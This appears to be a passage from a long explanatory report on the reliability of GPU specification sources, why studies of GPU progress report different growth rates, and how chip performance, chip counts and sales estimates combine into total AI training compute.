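Dense and sparse figures can also get mixed up between tables. The L40, a data-centre card, and the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, use the same chip, but the list gives 362.1 TFLOP/s for the L40 and 728.5 for the RTX 6000 Ada. The second figure is about twice the first, as one would expect if only the second included sparsity. The table of Blackwell laptop cards labels its FP16 column as sparse, while the table of console chips has one labelled dense, so a forecaster who combines tables has to read the heading of each.

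### Changes over time

Even the first row of the list, for the STG-2000, is different in an older copy on EncycloSearch. The older copy gives a launch date of 22 May 1995, a die of 90 mm² and a core clock of 12 MHz, while the current list gives 30 September 1995, 135 mm² and 75 MHz. The table does not indicate that these values have changed.

Recent rows change as well. A copy of the data-centre table from after early May 2026 has no rows for the T40 or the L40S. Another version has both, with references that editors retrieved in October and November 2026. Two forecasters who cite "Wikipedia, 2026" may therefore have used different data.

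Wikipedia keeps every past version of a page. The page history records the date and author of each edit, often with a short comment, and editors can discuss disputed figures on the talk page. A reader who knows when a forecaster copied the list can compare that version with the current one to see which numbers have changed. Nvidia's website has no public history of this kind.

### Why the newest rows are the least reliable

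Nvidia is partly to blame for the problems in the Blackwell rows. It published white papers for the A100 and H100 with SM counts, clock rates and peak throughput for each number format, but withheld much of this information when it launched the B200. The comparison table in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists "A Whole Lot" for the B200's CUDA cores and "To The Moon" for its boost clock instead of figures.

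Nvidia's current page on its eight-GPU boards doesn't list SM counts or clock rates for the B200, so Wikipedia's editors had to get those numbers elsewhere. Their FP32 and FP64 figures for the B200 agree with Nvidia's totals for eight GPUs.

Nvidia's pages also contradict each other. On 24 November 2026, the page on eight-GPU boards still listed Rubin's old memory bandwidth, almost a month after Nvidia had lowered the figure elsewhere. Nvidia does label the Rubin figures on that page as preliminary, but a careful editor could still copy an outdated number from Nvidia's own website.

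Professional publications make similar mistakes. A table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists BF16 performance as 2,250 TFLOP/s for the B200 and 5,000 for the B300. The B200 figure is dense and the B300 figure is sparse, so the B300 appears 2.2 times as fast, although the two chips' dense figures are about the same. The table also lists the B200's TF32 figure, 1,120 TFLOP/s, as its FP32 figure. Verda's FP16 figures are right, but it lists both chips at 37 TFLOP/s in FP32, about half of Nvidia's figure of 75.

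### TechPowerUp, Epoch AI and other databases

For the B200's FP16 peak alone, published figures differ by a factor of 18.

| Source | FP16 (TFLOP/s) | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 2,250 | dense, from the total for eight GPUs |
| HMC Tech | 2,250 and 4,500 | dense and sparse, both labelled |
| CodeSOTA | 4,500 | sparse, but labelled dense |
| Wikipedia's list | 1,191 | dense, at half the correct rate |
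| TechPowerUp (July 2024) | 248 | a placeholder for one die, with no Tensor Core figure |

TechPowerUp has a separate page for each card, which helps readers tell variants apart. In July 2024, its page *NVIDIA B200 SXM 192 GB* listed 132 SMs per die, the same number as an H100. That would make 264 for the package, but the real number is 148. The page carried the word "Placeholder" and a note that most specifications were unknown. Wikipedia's list has no such warning on its Blackwell rows, and readers who see a five-digit figure will probably assume that someone has checked it.

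The list doesn't always match the pages it cites. In September 2025, TechPowerUp gave the B100 a base clock of 1,665 MHz and a boost clock of 1,837 MHz, and said it launched in 2024. Wikipedia's list gives 700 MHz and 975 MHz, and shows no release.

HMC Tech's *NVIDIA A100 SXM vs NVIDIA B200 Full Specs* shows that a small listing can be better than a famous one. It includes the A100 SXM, separates dense from sparse figures, and lists FP16 multiplication with totals in FP16 and in FP32 separately. Other listings improve over time, as when IntuitionLabs announced in October 2026 that it had corrected values for three generations of Nvidia chips in its table.

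Epoch AI's hardware database is the best of these for measuring trends. It has separate columns for FP16 performance on ordinary cores and on Tensor Cores, which for the A100 SXM are 78 and 312 TFLOP/s. A user can still pick the wrong column, but both are labelled. Its rules require a separate name for each variant, such as "NVIDIA H100 SXM5 80GB" and "NVIDIA H100 PCIe". It defines "release date" and "price", and has fields for links to the data sheet and the price source. It also records which AI models developers trained on each chip, which helps forecasters leave out chips that are rarely used for training.

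The database's "ML OP/s" column can also mislead, because it gives each chip's highest performance in any format of 8 bits or more. For the A100, this is the INT8 figure of 624 trillion operations per second. The V100's Tensor Cores handle only FP16, so its highest figure is 125 trillion. The column therefore shows a 5-fold gain from the V100 to the A100, although FP16 performance rose 2.5-fold.

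Epoch AI's documentation also lists columns for INT8 and INT4 but none for FP8 or FP4. The INT8 rate can substitute for the FP8 rate on the H100, where the two are equal, but not on the B300, where the INT8 rate is a small fraction of the FP8 rate.

Epoch AI's database is probably the best place to start for a trend over many chips. Nvidia's product page is better for a single recent chip, and TechPowerUp can help with clock rates and variants once its page for that chip is no longer a placeholder. Wikipedia's list is still useful for finding out which products existed, and for technical figures on cards from before 2016.

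### How to check a row

The following steps take a few minutes per chip. The examples use the list's B200 row.

1. Save the version. Wikipedia's page history has a permanent link for each version. Record that link and the date, so that others can see the same numbers.

2. Identify the product. The name alone isn't enough. Write down the form factor, memory size and power rating, and make sure that all three belong to the same version. The list's B200 is an SXM module with 1,000 W, which matches the version on the eight-GPU board.

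3. Find Nvidia's figure for that product and read the footnotes. Divide by the number of GPUs if the figure is for a board or rack. Halve it if it includes sparsity, except for FP4 on the B300 and Rubin, where the ratio is different. For the B200, 36,000 ÷ 8 ÷ 2 = 2,250 TFLOP/s.

4. Work backwards from the listed peak. Divide it by the number of SMs and the Tensor Core clock, and compare the result with the FP16 rate for that generation: 1,024 operations per tick for the V100, 2,048 for the A100, 4,096 for the H100 and 8,192 for Blackwell. For the B200, 1,191.2 TFLOP/s ÷ 148 ÷ 1.830 GHz gives about 4,400, little more than half of what it should be.

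5. Compare the row with the previous generation. A new flagship chip that is only 1.2 times as fast and does less work per watt is possible, but it should make a reader suspicious. So should a value that is almost identical to the old one, like the H200's bandwidth.

6. Check the date separately. Decide whether to use announcement or first availability, and look up that date for every chip in the series. An exact day in the list says nothing about which kind of date it is, and a single date for a whole generation is a bad sign.

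7. Look for missing versions before fitting a trend. If the series uses SXM modules, it needs the A100 SXM, which has to come from another source. Remove the rows for whole servers, or divide their figures by the number of GPUs.

8. If two sources still disagree, keep both values and calculate the growth rate with each. If the result hardly changes, the disagreement doesn't matter for the forecast. If Wikipedia's value is clearly wrong, correct it and cite Nvidia's page, or explain the problem on the talk page.

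## Why studies of GPU progress report different growth rates

Studies can use correct specifications and still report different rates of GPU improvement. For 16-bit performance, Epoch AI reports growth of 36% a year and Del Sozzo and colleagues report 62%, although both took most of their figures from manufacturers' documents. Over five years, 36% a year multiplies performance by 4.7, and 62% multiplies it by 11. Most of the disagreement comes from choices about which processing units, chips and prices to count, and some of the rates agree once they measure the same thing.

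### How to fit a growth rate

If performance grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year. Plotting the logarithm against the launch date therefore turns steady growth into a straight line:

Y = α × e^(βt), so ln Y = ln α + βt

Here Y is performance, t is time in years, α sets the starting level and β is the slope of the line. The slope gives both of the usual results:

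Growth per year = e^β − 1

Doubling time = ln 2 / β

Real chips don't lie exactly on a line, so researchers use linear regression, which finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Four chips are enough to show the method.

| GPU | Year | Dense FP16 (TFLOP/s) | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 4.83 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 5.74 |
| H100 SXM | 2022 | 989 | 6.90 |
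| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 7.72 |

The regression slope is 0.422, which gives growth of e^0.422 − 1, or 53% a year, and a doubling time of 0.693 ÷ 0.422, or 1.64 years. Using only the V100 and B200 gives 51% a year. The fitted line is slightly steeper because the A100 lies below the line between those two.

Studies report growth rates in different units. Some use orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. A rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude per year is 38% a year, because 10^0.14 is about 1.38. Others give the time for a tenfold gain, and a tenfold gain in ten years is 26% a year.

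Rates of price change are especially easy to misread. If the price of one TFLOP/s falls 30% in a year, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as much performance, an increase of 43%. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, used data-centre GPUs from Epoch AI's hardware database to estimate that the price of FP16 performance falls 30% a year. Epoch AI also reports a rate of 30% for FP16, but for growth in FLOP/s per dollar, which is slower than the 43% growth implied by the paper's estimate.

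### The main studies

In 2017, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, estimated how quickly GPU performance per dollar was growing. It compared launch prices with peak FP32 figures, taken mainly from Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia and AMD GPUs. The best available performance per dollar seemed to increase tenfold every 10 to 16 years. A second dataset, with benchmark results instead of peak figures, showed a tenfold increase every 12 years.

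AI Impacts hadn't checked Wikipedia's calculations thoroughly, and it warned that inconsistent performance measures and prices had led to "many errors and confusions". Its researchers often found an error only because a result looked unbelievable, so they expected the remaining errors to favour results they found believable. The same could happen with Wikipedia's B200 row today, since a forecaster who expects progress to slow has little reason to question it.

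Three years later, AI Impacts repeated the exercise in *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). This time it also collected street prices, which are what online shops actually charged, with 38,138 price points for 352 GPUs. The price of computing power fell tenfold in about 17 years for FP32, 10 years for FP16 and 5 years for FP16 fused multiply-adds, a category that includes Tensor Cores.

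Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI (2022) merged two existing datasets into one of 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. They found that FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning. When cleaning the data, they dropped the FP16 figures of 20 GPUs because these were about 60 times lower than the FP32 figures and looked like mistakes. Some may have been correct, since Nvidia's Pascal gaming cards do FP16 at 1/64 of their FP32 rate.

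In 2023 Epoch AI fitted a doubling time of 2.3 years to the FP32 performance of 45 AI chips. The newer 36% rate for FP16 comes from Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, a page on Epoch AI's website.

The economists Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* whether generative AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. They measure GPU progress because one of their criteria is that the core technology keeps improving. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the paper used TechPowerUp's data on Nvidia and AMD GPUs of all classes and found that FP32 performance grew 23% a year.

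Del Sozzo and colleagues' study of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs covers the narrowest range of products and has the highest growth rate for performance. The table converts the main results to growth per year.

| Study | Chips | Measure | Published result | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Cheapest GPUs | FP32 per dollar | Tenfold in 10–16 years | 15–26% |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs | FP32 per dollar | Tenfold in 17 years | 15% |
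| AI Impacts, 2020 | Cheapest GPUs | FP16 multiply-adds per dollar | Tenfold in 5 years | 58% |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 GPUs | FP32 per dollar | Doubling in 2.46 years | 33% |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 26 machine learning GPUs | FP32 per dollar | Doubling in 2.07 years | 40% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 45 AI chips | FP32 | Doubling in 2.3 years | 35% |
| Rahman | AI chips from many makers | FP16, Tensor Cores separate | 36% a year | 36% |
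| Baily and colleagues | Nvidia and AMD GPUs | FP32, no Tensor Cores | 23% a year | 23% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs | FP16, fastest unit | 62% a year | 62% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 of these, with known prices | FP16 per dollar | 41% a year | 41% |

### Tensor Cores and the gap between 36% and 62%

Del Sozzo and colleagues use each chip's fastest unit for a number format, so their FP16 series switches from CUDA cores to Tensor Cores in 2017. Epoch AI treats Tensor Cores as a separate series. This choice visibly affects the measured growth rate, even with two chips per trend.

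| What the trend counts | Start (TFLOP/s) | End (TFLOP/s) | Gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA cores in FP32, C870 (2007) to B300 (2025) | 0.35 | 80 | 229 × | 35% |
| Fastest unit, FP32 then FP16, C870 to B300 | 0.35 | 2,250 | 6,400 × | 63% |
| Tensor Cores in FP16, V100 (2017) to B300 | 125 | 2,250 | 18 × | 44% |

The top two rows almost reproduce the published 36% and 62%. Both rows start and end with the same chips, so the difference between them comes entirely from the cores and number formats. On the B300, Tensor Cores in FP16 are 28 times as fast as CUDA cores in FP32. Spread over 18 years, a factor of 28 is an extra 20.4% a year, which raises annual growth from 35.2% to 63% (1.352 × 1.204 = 1.63).

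Del Sozzo and colleagues say their rate is higher than Epoch AI's because Epoch AI separates Tensor Cores from older units and covers about 170 devices of many kinds. The calculation suggests that separating the units matters much more than including the other devices.

The studies also cover different periods. The FP16 series in Epoch AI's table of chips starts with the P100 in 2016. Del Sozzo and colleagues start in 2007 and use FP32 figures for the years before the P100, so their trend includes the one-time gain from FP16 hardware as well as the one from Tensor Cores.

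There is a good case for pooling CUDA cores and Tensor Cores in a single growth rate. They share the limited space on a chip, so Nvidia can improve one by giving up some of the other. A growth rate for CUDA cores alone also measures a part of the chip that AI developers hardly use for training.

The argument for separating Tensor Core gains from the overall trend is that developers can switch to Tensor Cores only once. In 2023 Epoch AI also had Tensor Core FP16 figures for only eight chips, too few for a useful trend, so it reported a single jump of roughly eight to ten times. But the advantage of Tensor Cores has grown since they first appeared. FP16 on Tensor Cores was 8 times as fast as FP32 on CUDA cores in the V100, 15 times in the H100 and 30 times in the B200. Treating Tensor Cores as a single jump leaves out this later progress.

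Epoch AI also doesn't fully separate CUDA core figures from Tensor Core figures. Its ordinary FP16 series lists the H100 SXM at 130 TFLOP/s (a CUDA core figure) and the B200 at 2,200 (a Tensor Core figure), so the apparent 17-fold jump comes from mixing the two. If Rahman's fit included such rows, a trend for CUDA cores alone would probably be below 36%.

The 44% in the last row excludes both one-time gains, but it depends on the end date. The B300 has the same FP16 peak as the B200, so ending with the B200 in 2024 instead raises the rate to 51%.

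Baily and colleagues left out Tensor Cores entirely, an omission that matters more with each GPU generation. From the H100 to the B200, FP32 performance on CUDA cores rose only 12%, while FP16 performance on Tensor Cores rose 127%. Public charts can have the same limitation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) measures FP32 performance, with a note below the chart that modern AI training usually runs faster at lower precision.

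### Which chips to include

Epoch AI includes a chip in its database if developers used it to train a notable AI model or if its maker clearly designed it for machine learning. The list therefore contains Google's TPUs, chips from Amazon and several Chinese companies, and gaming cards such as the GTX 1080. This range suits a study of AI hardware in general, since developers have trained on many of these chips. A study limited to Nvidia would miss any progress by its competitors.

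Del Sozzo and colleagues object to broad studies because an ordinary regression counts each chip in the list equally, however few people bought it. Their own list has a milder version of the same problem, since it includes six versions of the K40 and also the B100, which Wikipedia's list marks as never released. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu counted two of those K40 versions as one product because the two had essentially identical specifications.

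For FP32, the choice of chips seems to affect the growth rate less than one might expect. In 2023 Epoch AI compared its AI chips with 1,948 general GPUs and found that both groups improved at nearly the same rate, although the AI chips were faster on average. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu got almost the same performance trend from 1,848 GPUs as from the 470 with known prices. It isn't clear why Baily and colleagues' rate of 23% is so much lower than the 35% in these broad datasets, though TechPowerUp's many laptop chips may be part of the reason.

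Chips can also appear to improve faster than they do because buyers switch to better ones. Price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine learning researchers used, compared with 2.46 years for all GPUs. But the machine learning GPUs went from middling price-performance among the older models to some of the best among the newer ones. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that some of the difference arose because laboratories bought better chips over time, so they preferred a doubling time of about 2.5 years. The 95% interval for the 26 machine learning GPUs is 1.54 to 3.13 years, which includes the figure for all GPUs.

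Another approach is to weight each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Epoch AI did this for 24 chips sold from 2023 to 2025 and found that performance per dollar grew 49% a year. This method gives little weight to chips that hardly anyone buys, but its results also change with what companies are allowed to sell. In the third quarter of 2024, buyers spent $3.4 billion on the H20, a slow chip made for export to China, which offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Removing those sales raises that quarter's average by about 8%, though no chip improved.

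### The best chip or the average chip

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 performance grew 62% a year across Nvidia's whole data-centre range, which includes modest cards for running small models. When they fitted a trend to the leading GPU of each year, the rate was 69%. This is the more relevant historical rate for a company that always buys the fastest chip.

Nvidia's leading chips have improved faster than the range as a whole in performance, but more slowly in performance per dollar. Their launch prices rose 23% a year, compared with 15% across the range. Dividing the leading chips' annual performance growth factor of 1.69 by their price growth factor of 1.23 gives growth of about 37% a year in performance per dollar, compared with 41% for the range.

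Studies define "top" chips differently. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu selected the chip with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month, which is often a cheap card rather than a powerful one. The price-performance of these chips doubled only every 2.95 years, a growth rate of 26% a year. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 69% for Del Sozzo and colleagues' leading chips, because it covers the best-value chips in FP32, while theirs covers the most powerful chips in FP16.

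### Launch prices, street prices and inflation

AI Impacts estimated that FP32 performance per dollar takes 17 years to improve tenfold, while Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated 8.2 years. Other results from the same studies explain much of the gap.

| Chips and prices | Time for a tenfold gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs, launch prices, 2006–2021 | 8.2 years | 33% |
| Best value in each month, launch prices | 9.8 years | 26% |
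| AI Impacts' cheapest FLOP/s, launch prices, 2007–2020 | 12.5 years | 20% |
| The same, 2011–2019 | 13.5 years | 19% |
| AI Impacts' cheapest FLOP/s, street prices, 2011–2020 | 17 years | 15% |

Studies find a lower growth rate when they count only the best-value cards or use street prices. Older cards get cheaper after launch, so street prices compare new chips with discounted old ones. At the start of 2011, the lowest street price per unit of FP32 performance was about a quarter below the lowest launch price. Cryptocurrency miners pushed up card prices from 2017, but ending the street-price series in 2016 changes the result only from 17 years to 16.

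AI Impacts took its street prices from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. These prices are a good measure for someone buying a few cards, but a poor guide for a company ordering thousands of data-centre GPUs. Launch prices are closer to what such a company pays, although many are missing or uncertain.

Epoch AI has used several kinds of price. For leading data-centre GPUs, it divides the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so the result includes the links between chips and the rest of the server. Its spending-weighted study uses the price of the GPU module alone. For Google's TPUs, that study uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, because Google built them mainly for its own use. By this measure, the TPU v6e offers almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, partly because the TPU's price doesn't include Nvidia's profit margin.

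Adjusting for inflation raises the growth rate by a few percentage points. The spending-weighted rate is 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in ordinary dollars. Del Sozzo and colleagues use ordinary dollars, so their 41% would be about 44% after adjusting for inflation of 2.5% a year. This widens the gap with Epoch AI's earlier 30%.

Number formats affect price trends as much as performance trends. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of 49% a year over nine years. But the comparison uses total processing performance, which for the GB300 is based on its FP4 peak. In FP16, the GB300 is only about 120 times as fast and 22 times as cost-effective. That is an improvement of 41% a year, the same rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for FP16 performance per dollar.

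Zheng and colleagues also fitted a trend using the lowest precision each GPU's Tensor Cores support. In that trend, the price of performance fell 41% a year, compared with 30% for FP16, so performance per dollar grew 69% a year instead of 43%. They used the slower FP16 trend for their forecast.

The figures reported by Baily and colleagues are slightly inconsistent. As Del Sozzo and colleagues summarise them, performance grew 23% a year, prices fell 1% and the cost of a TFLOP/s fell about 24%. The first two rates imply that the cost fell only 20% and that performance per dollar grew 24%. The reported 24% may be a sum of logarithmic rates, or it may be the growth in performance per dollar described as a fall in cost.

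### Short periods and sudden jumps

GPU progress comes in steps rather than at a steady rate, so a single step can determine the slope of a trend line fitted over a short period. AI Impacts' fastest rate, a tenfold improvement in 5 years, covers only 2015 to 2020, when Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu criticised the launch-price version of this estimate because it relied on nine data points. AI Impacts suggested that FP16 might be "catching up" as chip designers gave it more space, in which case the rapid growth would eventually end.

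The growth rate of the spending-weighted trend also depends on the period and method used. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. By the last quarter of 2025, the GB200 and GB300 made up 79% of spending, so the switch was largely complete. Comparing the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year, while the regression gives 49%. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36% to 66% includes both.

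Zheng and colleagues also estimate that prices fall 30% a year, which is faster than the fall between recent chips. They list FP16 prices of $92 per TFLOP/s for the V100 and $16 for the B200, a fall of 22% a year over seven years. Their fit probably includes the P100 or other chips without Tensor Cores, which would make the estimated fall steeper. They use the 30% rate to forecast costs as far as 2045. Over 20 years, a dollar would come to buy about 1,250 times as much computing power if prices fell 30% a year, but 144 times as much if they fell 22%.

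### Which question each rate answers

| Growth per year | Gain over five years | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.0 × | How quickly did the cheapest FP32 performance in online shops improve from 2011 to 2020? |
| 23% | 2.8 × | How quickly have Nvidia and AMD GPUs of all classes improved in FP32? |
| 36% | 4.7 × | How quickly has AI hardware improved in FP16, mostly without Tensor Cores? |
| 41% | 5.5 × | How quickly has FP16 performance per dollar grown across Nvidia's data-centre range? |
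| 49% | 7.3 × | How much more performance did AI chip buyers get per dollar from 2023 to 2025, counting lower precision? |
| 62% | 11 × | How quickly did 16-bit performance grow across Nvidia's data-centre range from 2007 to 2025, including one-time gains? |
| 69% | 14 × | How quickly did it grow for the leading chip of each year? |

Later studies often reuse such rates without the details behind them. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates the cost of Google's TPUs by comparing them with Nvidia GPUs from other dates. To adjust for the time between them, it assumes that performance per dollar improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.6-fold over three years. At 30% a year the improvement would be 2.2-fold, and at 41% it would be 2.8-fold. The choice of rate makes a modest difference over three years, but the error grows quickly in a long forecast.

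The rates in the table don't measure how much faster chips generate text, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index for this purpose that also covers memory and the links between chips (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

Rubin is a small test of these rates because it was released after the studies' data ends. The B200 reached 2,250 TFLOP/s in FP16 in 2024. Growth of 36% a year from there would give about 4,200 TFLOP/s in 2026, and 62% would give 5,900. The line through the four chips at the start of this section predicts 5,000. Rubin's peak is 4,000, slightly below the lowest prediction. In FP8, however, performance grew 97% a year from the B200 to Rubin, faster than any rate in the table.

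One new chip isn't enough to tell which long-run rate is right, and the 36% rate may have come close partly by luck, since it largely leaves out the Tensor Cores that produce Rubin's 4,000 TFLOP/s. But the result is consistent with Del Sozzo and colleagues' doubt that growth will continue at the rates they measured. They think lower precision and packages with several dies may soon bring smaller gains.

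## From chip performance to total AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, with a 90% range of four to six, while a GPU's peak FP16 performance grows by 1.4 to 1.7 times a year. Over five years, training compute would grow about 3,000-fold at the fivefold rate, while GPU performance would grow only 14-fold even at 1.7 times a year.

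### What drives the largest training runs

The compute used in a training run is the product of the number of chips, the training time, the peak performance of each chip and the utilisation, so its growth factor is the product of their growth factors. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each for the largest models since 2018.

Growth factors multiply, so they can't be turned into percentages of the total directly, but their logarithms add up. Suppose one factor doubles and another grows fourfold. The total grows eightfold, or three doublings, of which the first factor supplied one and the second two. Their shares are a third and two thirds. In general:

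Share of a factor = ln (its growth per year) / ln (total growth per year)

| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 × | 1.50–1.91 | 0.525 | 38% |
| Length of run | 1.53 × | 1.37–1.71 | 0.425 | 31% |
| Peak per chip | 1.41 × | 1.36–1.48 | 0.344 | 25% |
| Utilisation | 1.1 × | 1.0–1.2 | 0.095 | 7% |
| Product | 4.0 × | – | 1.389 | 100% |

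(The first three ranges cover 80% of Epoch AI's resampled results, and the last covers 90%. Rounding makes the shares add up to 101%.)

A quarter of the growth comes from better chips. The four factors multiply to 4.0, close to the 4.17 that Epoch AI gets by fitting training compute directly, so they seem to account for nearly all of the growth.

The newer rate of fivefold a year covers only language models. If chip performance grows 1.41 times a year, it accounts for 21% of that growth. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate of about 1.6 times a year for performance per chip since 2015, which raises the share to 29%. In a separate fit by Epoch AI, the length of runs grows 1.4 times a year. Dividing the fivefold growth by 1.6 for the chip, 1.4 for length and 1.1 for utilisation leaves a factor of 2.0, so the number of chips must have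 doubled every year, contributing 44% of the growth.

The result also depends on which models are included. The number of chips matters more when the analysis covers the five largest models instead of the ten largest. Starting the data in 2017 raises the growth in chip performance from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year, probably because few models from that year used Tensor Cores.

The length of training runs, one of the four factors, may soon stop growing. A developer that waits can start with better chips and algorithms, so a very long run can end up behind a shorter one that began later. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2) aren't worthwhile at current rates of progress. The longest runs would reach that limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and the other three factors continued at their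 current rates, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, or 46-fold over three years instead of 125-fold.

Developers could respond by adding chips faster. But according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power used for the largest runs already grows about 2.4 times a year, compared with 2.3 times for the world's stock of Nvidia chips. The largest runs can outgrow the stock only by taking a bigger share of it, which can't continue indefinitely.

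### More chips or better chips in the installed stock

Run length does not apply to the installed stock, so its growth depends only on the number of chips and the performance of each. The table adds up the quarterly estimates of Nvidia's sales that Epoch AI published in January 2026. Epoch AI converts each chip into H100 equivalents using its peak dense 8-bit performance.

| Third quarter of | GPUs sold | H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per GPU |
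|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | 0.86 |
| 2024 | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | 0.78 |
| 2025 | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 | 2.30 |

Computing power sold per quarter grew 6.9-fold over the two years, or 2.6 times a year. By the logarithm method, better chips account for 51% of this growth and more chips for 49%, but the split was very different in each year. From 2023 to 2024, Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many GPUs, but the average one got slightly worse because a quarter of them were H20s for China. From 2024 to 2025, the number of GPUs fell by 3%, and all of the growth came from the move to Blackwell.

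Even that second year's figures change if we count dies instead of GPUs, because each Blackwell GPU contains two dies. Nvidia sold 1.8 times as many dies in the third quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Excluding the H20, which distorts the comparison, the number of dies grew 2.4-fold and performance per die only 1.25-fold. The increase in dies therefore accounts for about four fifths of the combined growth in unit sales and apparent chip performance.

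Growth in new capacity has slowed since the boom that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI finds that computing power sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An earlier fit covering all of 2022 to 2025 gave 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

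The stock of compute can grow at a different rate from sales. The quarterly estimates add up to just under 7 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2024 and about 20 million a year later. The stock nearly tripled because so few chips had been sold before 2024. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

### Counting chips from revenue

Nobody can get these totals from a product list, because it says what Nvidia offers and not how much it sells. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database last updated on 24 November 2026, starts from company accounts instead. Epoch AI describes the procedure for Nvidia:

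1. Take the compute part of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which excludes networking. In the financial year to January 2025 this was $102.3 billion out of $115.3 billion.
2. Remove 1% to 5% for software and cloud services.
3. Divide the rest among chips, mainly from what Nvidia's executives say when they present quarterly results. The H20, for example, gets about 13% for February 2024 to April 2025.
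4. Divide each chip's revenue by its average price.

The $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to January 2025 equals about 300,000 GPUs at $37,000 each. Epoch AI's price range for the GB200 is $33,000 to $42,000, so the number could be anywhere from 262,000 to 333,000.

Price is a serious difficulty. Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, so part of its revenue comes from other equipment. The H200 costs more to make than the H100, but Nvidia doesn't report the two separately. Epoch AI accounts for this by drawing thousands of random prices from wide ranges.

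Jensen Huang has given sales totals that can be used to check Epoch AI's revenue model. By October 2025, he said, Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The model gives 4.3 million. For Blackwell, Huang gave a figure of 6 million GPUs, but he was counting dies, two per GPU, so the comparable number is 3 million. The model gives 2.5 million, which is 15% too low.

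Epoch AI uses other methods for other companies. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, an American chip company that arranges their production. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, of which about 65% came from custom processors. Google probably accounted for around 90% of that, or $12 billion. Epoch AI then estimates the price of a chip from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's profit margin. A chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500 at a 60% margin. For AMD, Epoch AI starts from a disclosed $5 billion of AI GPU revenue in 2024. For Huawei, it mostly combines other analysts' estimates, which can differ widely. SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000, perhaps counting only those made entirely in China.

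### How far the totals can be wrong

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was too high by a factor of 1.8. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of them and was "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million. The following month Amazon said it had 1.4 million. The difference was only about 0.7 million H100 equivalents, under 4% of the world total.

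Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but sales have grown so fast that this makes little difference. All the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, so removing all of them would lower the end-2025 total by 8%. Some are probably still in use. For leading chips since the V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, and chips can run finished models for longer than that.

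The delay between delivery and use matters more. Perhaps 4 million of the H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 weren't yet in operation. That is more than twice the total sold before 2024, so most of them must be newer chips that still needed a building, power or installation. A forecast of the compute developers can train on should exclude them.

The database also leaves out gaming cards and chips from several smaller makers, including Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI thinks the omitted AI chip families make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

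Companies sold about 4.5 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. By rough extrapolation at 2.5-fold annual growth, they would have sold another 22 million in the first three quarters of 2026, bringing the total to just over 40 million by the end of September.

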